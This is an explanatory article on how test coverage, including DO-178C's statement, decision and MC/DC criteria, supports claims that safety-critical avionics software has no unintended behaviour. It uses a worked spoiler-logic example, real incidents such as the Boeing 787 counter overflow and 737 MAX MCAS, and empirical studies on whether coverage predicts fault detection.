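# Test coverage and the limits of showing that safety-critical software has no unintended behaviour

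## Safety certification and the meaning of unintended behaviour

Test coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. It matters most for safety-critical software, whose misbehaviour can injure or kill people, such as the programs that run flight controls, car brakes or railway signals. Before a company can put such a system into service, it generally has to persuade a certifier, often a government agency, with evidence that the system is safe enough.

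Certification evidence has to support two claims, that the software does what people intended and that it does nothing else that is harmful. The first is easier to work on because the builders have a list of intended functions and can check each one. Unintended behaviour is anything a system does that its stakeholders did not intend, whether or not a written requirement forbids it. The second claim is harder because nobody has a list of such behaviour, and the set has no obvious boundary.

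Civil aviation has unusually explicit rules on unintended software behaviour. Builders of airborne software in most of the world follow DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. The European version, ED-12C, has the same content. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts both but lets companies propose an alternative, as set out in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

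### Requirements, tests, faults and failures

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do. In aviation, engineers write requirements in layers. They start with requirements for the whole system, allocate some of them to software, and refine those into high-level software requirements. For more critical software, they refine these again into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. Verification means checking that each layer satisfies the one above it, while validation means checking that the requirements themselves are complete and correct.

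A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. The source of the expected result is called the test oracle. It might be a table of values, a trusted older program, or an engineer's judgement. An engineer derives a requirements-based test from a written requirement without reading the code, and the requirement itself is the oracle. A result counts as wrong only if it conflicts with the oracle, so a test cannot detect an error that its oracle permits.

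A fault is a defect in the system, such as a wrong comparison in a line of code. A failure is the wrong behaviour that people see when something triggers the defect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds a step between the two, in which the fault produces an error, a wrong state inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if it reaches the outside. The paper calls a fault dormant until it produces an error. Software does not wear out, so a design fault is present from installation and can lie dormant for years until an input triggers it.

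Aviation documents use these words slightly differently. The FAA calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation a "development error". Such an error leaves a fault behind, and the FAA distinguishes it in its guidance from a failure, in which a part stops functioning as intended.

### Assurance levels and the one-in-a-billion figure

Certifiers want more evidence when the possible consequences are worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions, meaning the effects of failures and errors on the aircraft and on people, into five classes by severity. Each class has an acceptable average probability per flight hour. The system safety process assigns the software an assurance level, from A down to E, based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to.

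| Level | Worst failure condition | What it means | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
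| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |

The figure for catastrophic conditions, one in a billion per flight hour, rests on a rough estimate and an assumption made in the 1960s, during work on Concorde. The British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of those came from aircraft systems, which gave a budget of one in ten million. Analysing every hazard together against that budget proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The resulting figure is still extremely demanding, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to accumulate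 a billion hours.

For hardware, engineers can approach such low failure rates by using redundant units. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if the units fail independently. Two computers that run the same program share all of its faults, and an input that triggers a fault in one will trigger it in the other. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent, and it generally does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

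Software therefore gets different treatment. The FAA's guidance still allows builders of simple systems to find mistakes by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For complex systems, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Builders may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible outcome, the more rigorous this work has to be. Classifying a program as level A means that its developers met the level A objectives, not that anyone has measured it to fail less than once in a billion hours.

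### Three kinds of unintended behaviour

Suppose a requirement allows the ground spoilers, hinged panels on the wing that reduce lift after touchdown, to deploy only when both main wheels carry weight.

A programmer may have left in a bench-testing routine that deploys the spoilers whenever a certain maintenance message arrives. The routine is extra code that implements no requirement, and it will stay dormant in the aircraft until somebody sends the message.

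The programmer may instead have typed "or" where the requirement has "and". The code then breaks its requirement, because it deploys the spoilers with only one wheel on the runway.

Flawless code can also behave in a way nobody wanted because the requirement is wrong. In a strong crosswind, a pilot may touch down on one wheel first, and the other may stay light for several seconds. During that time the spoilers stay shut, as the requirement specifies, so the wing keeps lifting and the brakes have little grip.

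Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), engineers at Boeing, drew a diagram for the FAA in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* that shows both extra code and broken requirements. It has two overlapping regions, one for the requirements and one for the implementation. Code in the overlap is either correct or incorrect. The part of the implementation outside the requirements is "unspecified function", which may or may not be unintended, since sometimes a requirement is missing. The part of the requirements outside the implementation is function that was required but never built, which also breaks a requirement.

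The diagram has no place for a wrong requirement. In the analysis they built on it, Chilenski and Kurtz assumed that every high-level requirement was correct and necessary, although some might be missing. That assumption was reasonable for comparing ways of measuring coverage, but it leaves out a real source of accidents. Avižienis and colleagues explicitly include this source in their definition of failure, under which a system can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

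Tests are much better at finding some of these problems than others. Requirements-based tests are good at finding code that violates a requirement. An engineer who reads "both main wheels" will eventually try the case with one wheel loaded, and the spoilers will move when they should not. The test still has to use an input that triggers the fault, but in principle nothing prevents it from doing so.

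Extra code is harder to detect, because an engineer working from the requirements has no reason to send the maintenance message. Somebody might send it by luck, or while testing abnormal inputs, and would then see the spoilers move. Even so, if the requirements don't cover what the extra code does, the engineer has no expected result to compare it with. A more promising approach is structural coverage, which looks for code that the tests never ran. Chilenski and Kurtz note that the two kinds of check are complementary, because looking for requirements without tests will generally find missing function but not unspecified function, and looking for code without tests will generally do the reverse.

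Requirements-based testing cannot show that a requirement is wrong, no matter how many tests are run. Every test derived from the spoiler requirement will pass, because the test and the code inherit the same mistake. Finding the mistake requires an oracle from outside the requirements document, such as a pilot in a simulator who notices that the aircraft is not slowing down.

### Why passing tests cannot show absence

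A failed test shows that there is a fault in the program or in the test, but a passed test is an observation of only one input with the program in one internal state. The claim that software has no unintended behaviour applies to every input in every state the software can reach. Passed tests alone can establish that claim only if they include all of those cases.

Testing cannot cover every possible case for most programs. A function with two 32-bit inputs and no memory has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 585 years. Flight control programs also store many values. If the function's result depended on just one stored 32-bit value as well as its inputs, there would be 2⁹⁶ cases, and testing them all would take about 2.5 trillion years.

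In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of the problem, that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. He drew this conclusion from the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying all 2⁵⁴ of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. Hardware has since improved, and at a billion tests a second the same job would take about 208 days, which is feasible. But programs have grown by far more than ten bits of input, and even ten more bits would raise the time to about 585 years.

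Dijkstra acknowledged that the multiplier will only ever perform a tiny fraction of those multiplications, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the user has to insist that all of them be right. He added that larger programs are less likely to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like *p* to the power N. With a thousand components, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, that comes to about 37 percent.

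*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a small finite set of inputs is an exception, because somebody can try them all. Two 8-bit inputs, for example, make only 65,536 cases. Passing all of them shows that the function has no bugs, provided that its result depends on nothing else. Even then, the tests show only that the function agrees with the oracle. Completing the 585-year run would show that the program meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements are right.

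Dijkstra concluded that people cannot show a program is correct by treating it as a black box, and that they have to look at its internal structure. He had mathematical proof in mind. Measuring which parts of the code the tests have run is a much weaker way to examine that structure.

### What DO-178C requires

Section 6.1 of DO-178C requires the executable object code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft, to satisfy the software requirements and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". The code must also respond correctly to abnormal inputs and conditions. Confidence is weaker than proof and comes in degrees, which makes a scale of assurance levels possible.

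DO-178C is largely a set of objectives, with little explanation of why meeting them makes software acceptable. Holloway and Graydon (2018), two NASA researchers working for the FAA, tried to reconstruct the missing argument in *Explicate '78*. They found that the argument for level D rests mainly on two claims, that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Much of the evidence comes from reviews, tests and traceability, the record that links each requirement to its source and to its tests. A second layer of argument, about whether to trust that evidence, rests on the processes of planning, version control and quality assurance. Level C extends the argument to low-level requirements and software architecture, and level B adds independence, which means that someone other than the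 author does certain checks.

Two of their findings bear on unintended behaviour. They could often find no stated reason, in DO-178C or its supporting document, why a given set of objectives should be enough, and had to supply a sentence amounting to "these are sufficient for level D". They also found that the whole argument depends on a separate system safety process and on correct system requirements. Software can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail to perform its intended function. DO-178C therefore leaves errors like the wrong spoiler requirement mostly to the system safety process, and if that process misses the error, software that correctly implements the requirement will reproduce it in the aircraft.

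Structural coverage is one item in this collection, and builders need it only at levels A to C. George Romanski of the certification firm Verocel gives two good practical reasons for it in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Code that the requirements-based tests never execute points to incomplete requirements or to behaviour beyond them, and testing needs an agreed stopping point. Romanski also describes structural coverage analysis as showing that there is no unintended functionality, which goes further than the wording of DO-178C. For example, the spoiler code with "or" in place of "and" can run during every test and still be wrong.

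A learned component, such as a neural network trained on data, reopens the question of unintended behaviour for two reasons. Engineers cannot trace its numerical weights to requirements, and millions of images may have to replace a written description of something like a runway, as Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*. Training can then introduce behaviour that the usual certification activities neither measure nor prevent, and reviewers cannot find it by looking for a line of code that no requirement calls for.

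## Measuring structural coverage and resolving the gaps

Engineers who follow DO-178C measure structural coverage near the end of testing. They first write the requirements, derive tests from them, and check that every requirement has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. They then run those tests on a copy of the program that records which parts of the code execute. Usually some parts don't run, and the engineers have to explain each one.

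The previous edition, DO-178B, introduced this arrangement in 1992. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), published by NASA, quotes RTCA's account of the reasoning. The drafters realised that requirements-based tests may never run code that implements no requirement, and they found a "technically feasible solution" in structural coverage. If the tests show that every intended function works and also run all of the code, the software is less likely to contain code that does something else. RTCA claims only that the combination gives "a greater level of confidence" that the software has no unintended functions.

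### Why the tests must come from the requirements

Statement coverage of 90 percent means that the requirements-based tests ran 90 percent of the program's statements. The other 10 percent did not run because something is wrong with the tests, the requirements or the code itself.

The quickest way to raise coverage is to read the unexecuted code and write tests that make it run. The leftover bench-testing routine that deploys the spoilers when a maintenance message arrives shows up as a gap because none of the requirements-based tests sends that message. A tester in a hurry could find the message in the code, send it, and record "spoilers deploy" as the expected result because that is what the code does. The test would pass and coverage would reach 100 percent, but the routine would still be in the aircraft, and the coverage gap that was the only sign of it would be gone.

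Hayhurst and colleagues call this structural testing and have other objections to it. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, because there is no code for it to base a test on. Testers also tend to take their expected results from the code, so the program is checked against itself. At best, such tests confirm that the compiler and processor carry out the source code faithfully. The tutorial also discourages the phrase "MC/DC testing", because MC/DC is a coverage measure, not a testing method.

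Some of the confusion dates back to DO-178A, the edition before DO-178B, which called for structural testing without defining it. DO-178B dropped the term, but Hayhurst and colleagues still listed the practice among common mistakes nine years later. DO-178C now states explicitly that only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage, and that tests of abnormal inputs must come from requirements too, as *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains. RTCA counts code as exercised only if a test both ran it and compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. An engineer who finds a gap can study the code to understand it, but any new test has to start from a requirement.

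### Recording which code ran

Most coverage tools instrument the program by adding small probes that record what executes. For statement coverage, a probe only has to record that the program reached a certain point. For the stricter criteria, it also has to record whether each part of a logical expression was true or false.

The probes added to measure coverage make the instrumented program slightly different from the one that will fly. They take up memory and processor time, which can upset software that has to respond within milliseconds. They can also change what the compiler does. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an expression that calls two functions, where the second relies on a side effect of the first. The compiler happens to call them in the right order, but reverses them when probes are added. The usual safeguard is to run the same tests on both versions and compare the results.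 Hardware monitors avoid changing the code, but they generally detect when the processor fetches instructions, and a modern processor may fetch an instruction into its cache and never execute it.

Coverage tools can also be wrong. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) identified 31 commercial tools and built a prototype set of test programs for checking them. They found anomalies in all three tools they tried it on, partly because people in the industry disagreed about what the coverage criteria meant. If nobody checks a tool's output by other means, the software's developers have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that they can rely on it.

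### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Suppose the builders correct the spoiler requirement that caused trouble in a crosswind. The spoilers should now deploy when both main wheels carry weight, or when the wheels are spinning faster than a set speed. The programmer writes "if (A and B) or C then deploy", where A means that the left wheel carries weight, B that the right wheel does, and C that the wheels are spinning fast enough.

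A, B and C are conditions, which are true-or-false expressions with no "and", "or" or "not" inside them. The whole expression is a decision. DO-178C has three criteria for how thoroughly tests must exercise such code, each stricter than the last. For comparison, the table also includes multiple condition coverage, which DO-178C does not require.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Required at levels | Fewest tests for the spoiler code |
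|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also make every condition both true and false, and show that each one changes the outcome on its own | A | 4 |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | None | 8 |

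Decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program.

Other industries have similar scales. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D, the most demanding of its four automotive safety integrity levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends it at SIL 4, its highest level. At lower levels, both standards give more weight to simpler criteria, such as statement and branch coverage.

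A single landing with both wheels loaded achieves statement coverage of the spoiler code, because it runs the one statement that the decision controls. The same test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

Decision coverage needs a second test in which the spoilers stay shut. The engineer might choose a landing with only the right wheel loaded and the wheels not yet spinning. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had left out B and C and written "if A then deploy".

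Tests can make every condition take both values and still miss errors in the decision's logic. If all three conditions are true in one test and false in the other, each condition and the decision take both values. But "A", "B", "C" and "A and B and C" would all give the same two results as the correct code. MC/DC therefore requires separate evidence for each condition.

### A worked MC/DC test set

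Four tests achieve MC/DC for the spoiler decision. Their names give the values of A, B and C in order, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Left wheel loaded (A) | Right wheel loaded (B) | Wheels spinning fast (C) | Spoilers deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| FTF | No | Yes | No | No |
| TFF | Yes | No | No | No |
| TFT | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

To isolate a condition, the engineer looks for two tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it:

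- TTF and FTF isolate A. The right wheel is loaded and the wheels are not spinning fast in either test, so only the left wheel can account for the difference.
- TTF and TFF isolate B in the same way.
- TFF and TFT isolate C. The right wheel is light in both, so the spoilers depend on the spinning wheels.

Chilenski and Kurtz describe what makes this possible. A can affect the outcome only while B is true and C is false. If B were false, "A and B" would be false regardless of A, and if C were true, the spoilers would deploy anyway. C can affect the outcome only while at least one of A and B is false.

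The four tests catch both mistakes that the weaker criteria missed. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the spoilers would wrongly deploy in FTF. If the programmer had left out B and C, the spoilers would wrongly deploy in TFF.

In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. The smaller number is easiest to see when all the conditions are joined by "and". One test sets every condition true, and each further test makes a single condition false, which should turn the whole decision false. If the conditions are all joined by "or", the first test sets every condition false, and each further test makes a single condition true.

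MC/DC needs four tests instead of eight for the spoiler decision, but the difference grows quickly as conditions are added. Hayhurst and colleagues report on roughly 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five avionics units, taken from two airplane models in 1995. About 93 percent of the expressions had only one or two conditions, but 42 had more than fifteen, and two had at least 36. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination requires nearly 69 billion. At 100 tests a second, that would take almost 22 years.

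### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The three pairs above satisfy unique-cause MC/DC, the original form, in which only one condition may change between the two tests in a pair. Masking MC/DC also allows other conditions to change, as long as the decision's logic guarantees that they don't affect the result.

Suppose the engineer replaces TFT with FFT, a test in which neither wheel is loaded but both are spinning fast. No other test in the set differs from FFT only in C, so the set fails unique-cause MC/DC. Under masking MC/DC, the engineer can pair FFT with FTF. Both B and C change between these tests, but A is false in both, so "A and B" stays false and only C can have changed the outcome. The new set would also reveal the error if a programmer had misplaced the brackets and written "A and (B or C)", which the original set would not.

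Masking gives engineers more test pairs to choose from. For the decision "(A or B) and (C or D)", three pairs isolate A under unique-cause and nine do under masking. This makes it easier to show that existing requirements-based tests are good enough, but engineers must analyse the logic of each decision.

Some decisions cannot satisfy unique-cause. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", DO-178B treats the two appearances of A as separate conditions. Unique-cause would require the first A to change while the second stays the same, which is impossible because they are the same variable. With masking, the engineer can set B true and C false. The second bracket is then false whatever A is, so changing A can affect the outcome only through the first bracket.

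DO-178B described only the unique-cause form because research on masking was still in progress. In February 2001 a group of certification authorities agreed that masking should count as MC/DC, and DO-178C includes it in the definition. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an analysis by Chilenski that found no significant difference between the two forms in detecting errors, but they warn against relying on it, partly because it had not been reviewed externally and partly because the purpose of MC/DC is to judge the tests.

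Because the measurement depends on the code, the same tests can be sufficient for one program and insufficient for another that does the same job. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a power system with two generators. The system should shed part of the electrical load if one generator fails and all of it if both fail. Three tests cover the failure of the first generator, the second, and both. If the programmer sets the partial-load flag with an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one input is true, these tests achieve full MC/DC. An equivalent version built from "and", "or" and "not" needs a fourth test in which both generators work. So the first version could reach full coverage without any test checking that the system sheds no load when both generators work. That test ought to come from the requirements, even if coverage is already complete.

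Splitting one long decision into several short ones can also lower the number of tests needed, because a test can then count for a condition that affects the result of its own line, even if a later line hides the effect. Hayhurst and colleagues avoid this in their manual method for assessors by drawing the code as a circuit of logic gates, tracing each test through it, and not counting a test for any gate whose result never reaches an output that the test checks.

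### What an uncovered line can mean

When tests leave code uncovered, engineers have to find out why. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, and NASA's handbook for software projects give the same four explanations.

| Explanation | Example in the spoiler software | What the engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A requirement covers a failed wheel sensor, but nobody tested it | Write a test from the existing requirement |
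| Missing requirement | The code sensibly ignores impossible wheel speeds, but no requirement mentions them | Write the requirement, then tests for it |
| Extraneous or dead code | The bench-testing routine | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Functions for another aircraft model | Show that nothing can activate them by accident |

A coverage gap is simplest to resolve when it comes from a missing test, which can then be added. If the new test fails, there was a fault that the earlier tests missed.

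Where a requirement is missing, somebody has to decide whether the software should behave that way at all. Coverage can expose unintended behaviour at this point, but a careless team can miss it by writing a requirement to match whatever the code does. That would close the gap, just as writing a test from the code would. As a safeguard, DO-178C classes a requirement that adds behaviour beyond the level above as a derived requirement, and the developers have to give a reason for it and pass it to the system safety process. A safety engineer who reads "deploy the spoilers on receipt of a maintenance message" is likely to object.

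Extraneous code is code that results from a development error and traces to no requirement. DO-178C introduced the term to widen the older idea of dead code, which covers only code that cannot run. The bench-testing routine is extraneous but not dead, because the right message could trigger it. Builders normally have to remove extraneous code. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, they may leave it in the source files if they show that it is absent from the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

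Extraneous code does not always leave a coverage gap. If the unwanted behaviour is in statements that run on every cycle, ordinary tests will execute them and the coverage tool will mark them as covered. Finding it then depends on someone tracing the code back to the requirements and noticing that part of it implements none of them.

Deactivated code is included on purpose and traces to a requirement, but it should not run in the aircraft in question. Developers have to identify it during planning and have to design a mechanism that prevents accidental activation. If the code runs in some other configuration, they test it in that configuration. If it should not run in any, DO-178C allows them to develop it to a lower assurance level or verify it less thoroughly. Developers under pressure have a motive to call leftover code "deactivated", because they can then keep it. The FAA's *DO-178B/C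 Differences Tool* (2014) notes that the new definition corrects "numerous misconceptions" about the term, and it directs FAA engineers to check that applicants use it correctly.

The list of four omits simple coding mistakes, which can also cause a gap. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" is the exclusive "or", but the programmer has typed "B and (B xor C)". Four reasonable requirements-based tests all pass. They would have achieved MC/DC on correct code, but on the faulty code they leave one combination at the "xor" untested. An engineer who goes back to the requirement for a suitable test might make A and C true and B false. The requirement calls for a true result, but the program gives a false one. Coverage measurement showed only that another test was needed, and the engineer found the fault by comparing the program's result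 with the requirement. A tester who had copied the expected result from the code would have recorded "false" as correct and missed the fault.

Some code is hard to reach with any test, such as a branch that handles a hardware state the test equipment cannot produce. NASA allows projects to close such gaps by inspection or analysis. Either method leaves a written reason that others can examine, which is more useful than a high coverage percentage with no explanation for the uncovered code.

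### Data and control coupling

Every component can reach full coverage separately while the connections between components go untested. Suppose one component calculates wheel speed in knots and the spoiler component expects metres per second. If engineers test each with its own simulated inputs, both can pass with full MC/DC. In the aircraft, the spoiler component would read 40 knots as 40 metres per second, nearly twice the true speed.

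This is an example of data coupling, in which one component depends on data that another controls. In control coupling, one component influences whether or when another runs. At levels A to C, builders must analyse whether their requirements-based tests exercised both kinds. Reviews of the design and source code should already have checked that the interfaces are right, so this analysis, like the rest of structural coverage, is a check on how good the tests are.

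Coupling coverage is less well defined than the other criteria. In 2007, Chilenski and Kurtz still listed as an open question whether the amount of coupling coverage should depend on the assurance level. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) described coupling analysis as difficult because it had so little tool support.

### Code added by the compiler

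The compiler that turns source code into machine code may add instructions, for example to check that a program stays within the bounds of a list. Full coverage of the source code is little evidence that the tests have exercised these additions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement of a logic-heavy program might cover 75 percent or less of the machine-level statements.

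At level A, builders therefore have to identify any machine code they cannot trace directly to the source and verify that it is correct. Rapita Systems' *Verifying additional code for DO-178C* distinguishes this from coverage analysis, which measures only what the tests exercised. DO-178C extended the check from compilers to linkers and any other tool that helps produce the executable program, but it does not specify how to do the verification. A common approach is to compile a representative set of source code samples and inspect the machine code the compiler generates for each one. Chilenski and Kurtz found that some features of object-oriented languages call for coverage of the source code and others for coverage of the machine code. They concluded that builders who use such features at levels A to C may need to measure both, or measure the machine code and trace it to the source.

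DO-178C lets developers of any software measure coverage directly on the machine code. This includes code the compiler adds, but checking that every machine-level branch goes both ways is not equivalent to MC/DC. Many compilers evaluate "(A and B) or C" from left to right and stop as soon as they know the answer. Chilenski and Kurtz showed that three tests can then cover every branch. For example, if A, B and C take the values TTF, TFT and FTF, every branch is covered, but B never changes the outcome on its own, and all three tests would pass if the programmer had written only "A".

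The difference between branch coverage and MC/DC grows with the length of the expression. Chilenski and Kurtz found that the two need the same minimum number of tests in 75 percent of expressions with three conditions, but in 12 percent of expressions with six.

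## Faults that full structural coverage leaves undetected

A set of tests can fully satisfy MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion in DO-178C, and still miss a fault in a decision they cover. As before, A and B stand for weight on the left and right wheels, and C for wheels spinning fast. If the programmer of the spoiler code types an exclusive "or" by mistake, "(A and B) or C" becomes "(A and B) xor C". Unlike an ordinary "or", an exclusive "or" is false when both sides are true.

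| A, B, C | Required result | Result of the faulty code | Among the four tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | Deploy | Stay shut | No |
| TTF | Deploy | Deploy | Yes |
| TFT | Deploy | Deploy | Yes |
| TFF | Stay shut | Stay shut | Yes |
| FTT | Deploy | Deploy | No |
| FTF | Stay shut | Stay shut | Yes |
| FFT | Deploy | Deploy | No |
| FFF | Stay shut | Stay shut | No |

The two versions differ only in TTT, which is not among the four tests, so all four pass. The tests also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, because the same pairs isolate A, B and C in both versions. The coverage tool therefore reports 100 percent, so the engineers have no gap to investigate.

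TTT is a landing with both main wheels loaded and spinning fast, which describes most landings on a dry runway. An engineer working from the requirement would probably test an ordinary landing anyway, but MC/DC does not require it. In the correct code, changing any one condition of TTT leaves the spoilers deployed, so TTT cannot help show that a condition independently affects the outcome. A tool that reduces a set of tests to the smallest one with full MC/DC would remove TTT.

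Three conditions have eight combinations, and the four tests check the result for only four of them. So 2⁴, or 16, decisions would pass every test, and 15 of them are wrong. With five conditions and six tests, 2²⁶, or about 67 million, decisions would pass. These counts show how much behaviour the tests leave unchecked, but they exaggerate the danger, because nobody would write most of these decisions by accident and some would show up as coverage gaps.

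MC/DC also does not check whether the numbers inside a condition are correct. C compares the wheel speed with a set value, say 72 knots. Tests at 0 and 130 knots make the condition false and true, and both would still pass if the programmer had typed 27 instead of 72. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports an error of this kind in the software of HETE-2, a scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. A threshold that should have been 0.0017453 radians per second was 1.7453 in the code, a thousand times too high. Functional tests based on the specification caught it.

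### Omitted code, elapsed time and wrong requirements

Coverage measures the share of existing code that tests exercise, so missing code does not lower it. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) lists ten real faults from two parts of the software for an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to a patient. Most were omissions. For example, the software could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Tests could have run every line of that program without revealing the omission. If a requirement had covered this case, a test derived from it would have failed, but according to the paper, the specification left the outcome unclear in some cases.

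Other faults are in code that every test runs, but they appear only after it has been running for a long time. The FAA (2015) warned in a directive about the Boeing 787's generator control units, the computers that manage the aircraft's generators. A software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode. According to the FAA notice quoted in IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power*, all four main units could do this at the same moment, in any phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all its AC power, and the pilots might lose control.

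The 248 days fit a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and stores the total as a signed 32-bit integer. Such an integer overflows at 2³¹, which the counter would reach after 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.6 days. The statement that adds one would run almost as soon as any test began, and a coverage tool would then mark it as covered. The statement contains no decision, so MC/DC requires no further tests of it. To see the failure, an engineer has to leave the unit on for eight months or start the counter close to its limit.

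Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, according to HeraldNet's *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*. The FAA first required operators to switch the power off at regular intervals. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that requirement with an order to install new software.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a wrong requirement. Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and could activate repeatedly. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Indonesia's accident investigators listed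 the reliance on a single sensor as one of the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

MCAS moved the stabiliser when the sensor reading was high, as its designers had specified. A test of that requirement would pass, and the code could have full MC/DC. Boeing tested an unintended activation with pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the trials reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the false sensor reading that might cause it. The simulator pilots therefore never faced the stall warning and other alerts that the crews of the two flights faced. The revised software compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

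### Does higher coverage go with finding more faults?

These cases prove that tests with full coverage can miss serious faults, but they don't show how much coverage helps on average. To measure that, researchers need programs with known faults, which they usually make by mutation. A tool produces many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed condition. The tests have "killed" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Researchers use the share of mutants killed to estimate how well the tests would find real faults.

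Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' own tests, 1,000 at each of several sizes (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). They measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it killed, then calculated how closely the subsets' rankings on these two measures agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

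The correlation between code coverage and mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95 when the size of the test subsets was ignored. But a larger set of tests will generally run more code and kill more mutants, so size alone could produce much of that correlation. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation always fell, usually to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a library that handles dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. At the other extreme, the correlation for Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

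Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of mutants that each subset of tests killed, counting only mutants in code the subset had run. In the database program HSQLDB, subsets with higher coverage tended to kill a smaller share, with a correlation of −0.35. Some of HSQLDB's tests ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that stricter coverage criteria predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did, and suggested that the aviation rule on MC/DC may therefore raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their evidence for this is thin, because even the developers' complete test suites reached only 9 to 70 percent on the strictest criterion they measured, which requires every combination of conditions. Several earlier studies had found that the benefit of coverage appears mainly at high levels, and Inozemtseva and Holmes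 acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect. They argue that it would be of little use to most developers, who never reach high coverage, but builders of level A software are required to reach it.

At the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Rahul Gopinath's team used one existing set of tests from each of many projects, instead of many subsets of the tests from a few projects. They argued that this is closer to practice, because a developer normally has one set of tests and wants to know if it is any good. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than block, branch or path coverage did, and adding the number of tests to the model did not improve the prediction.

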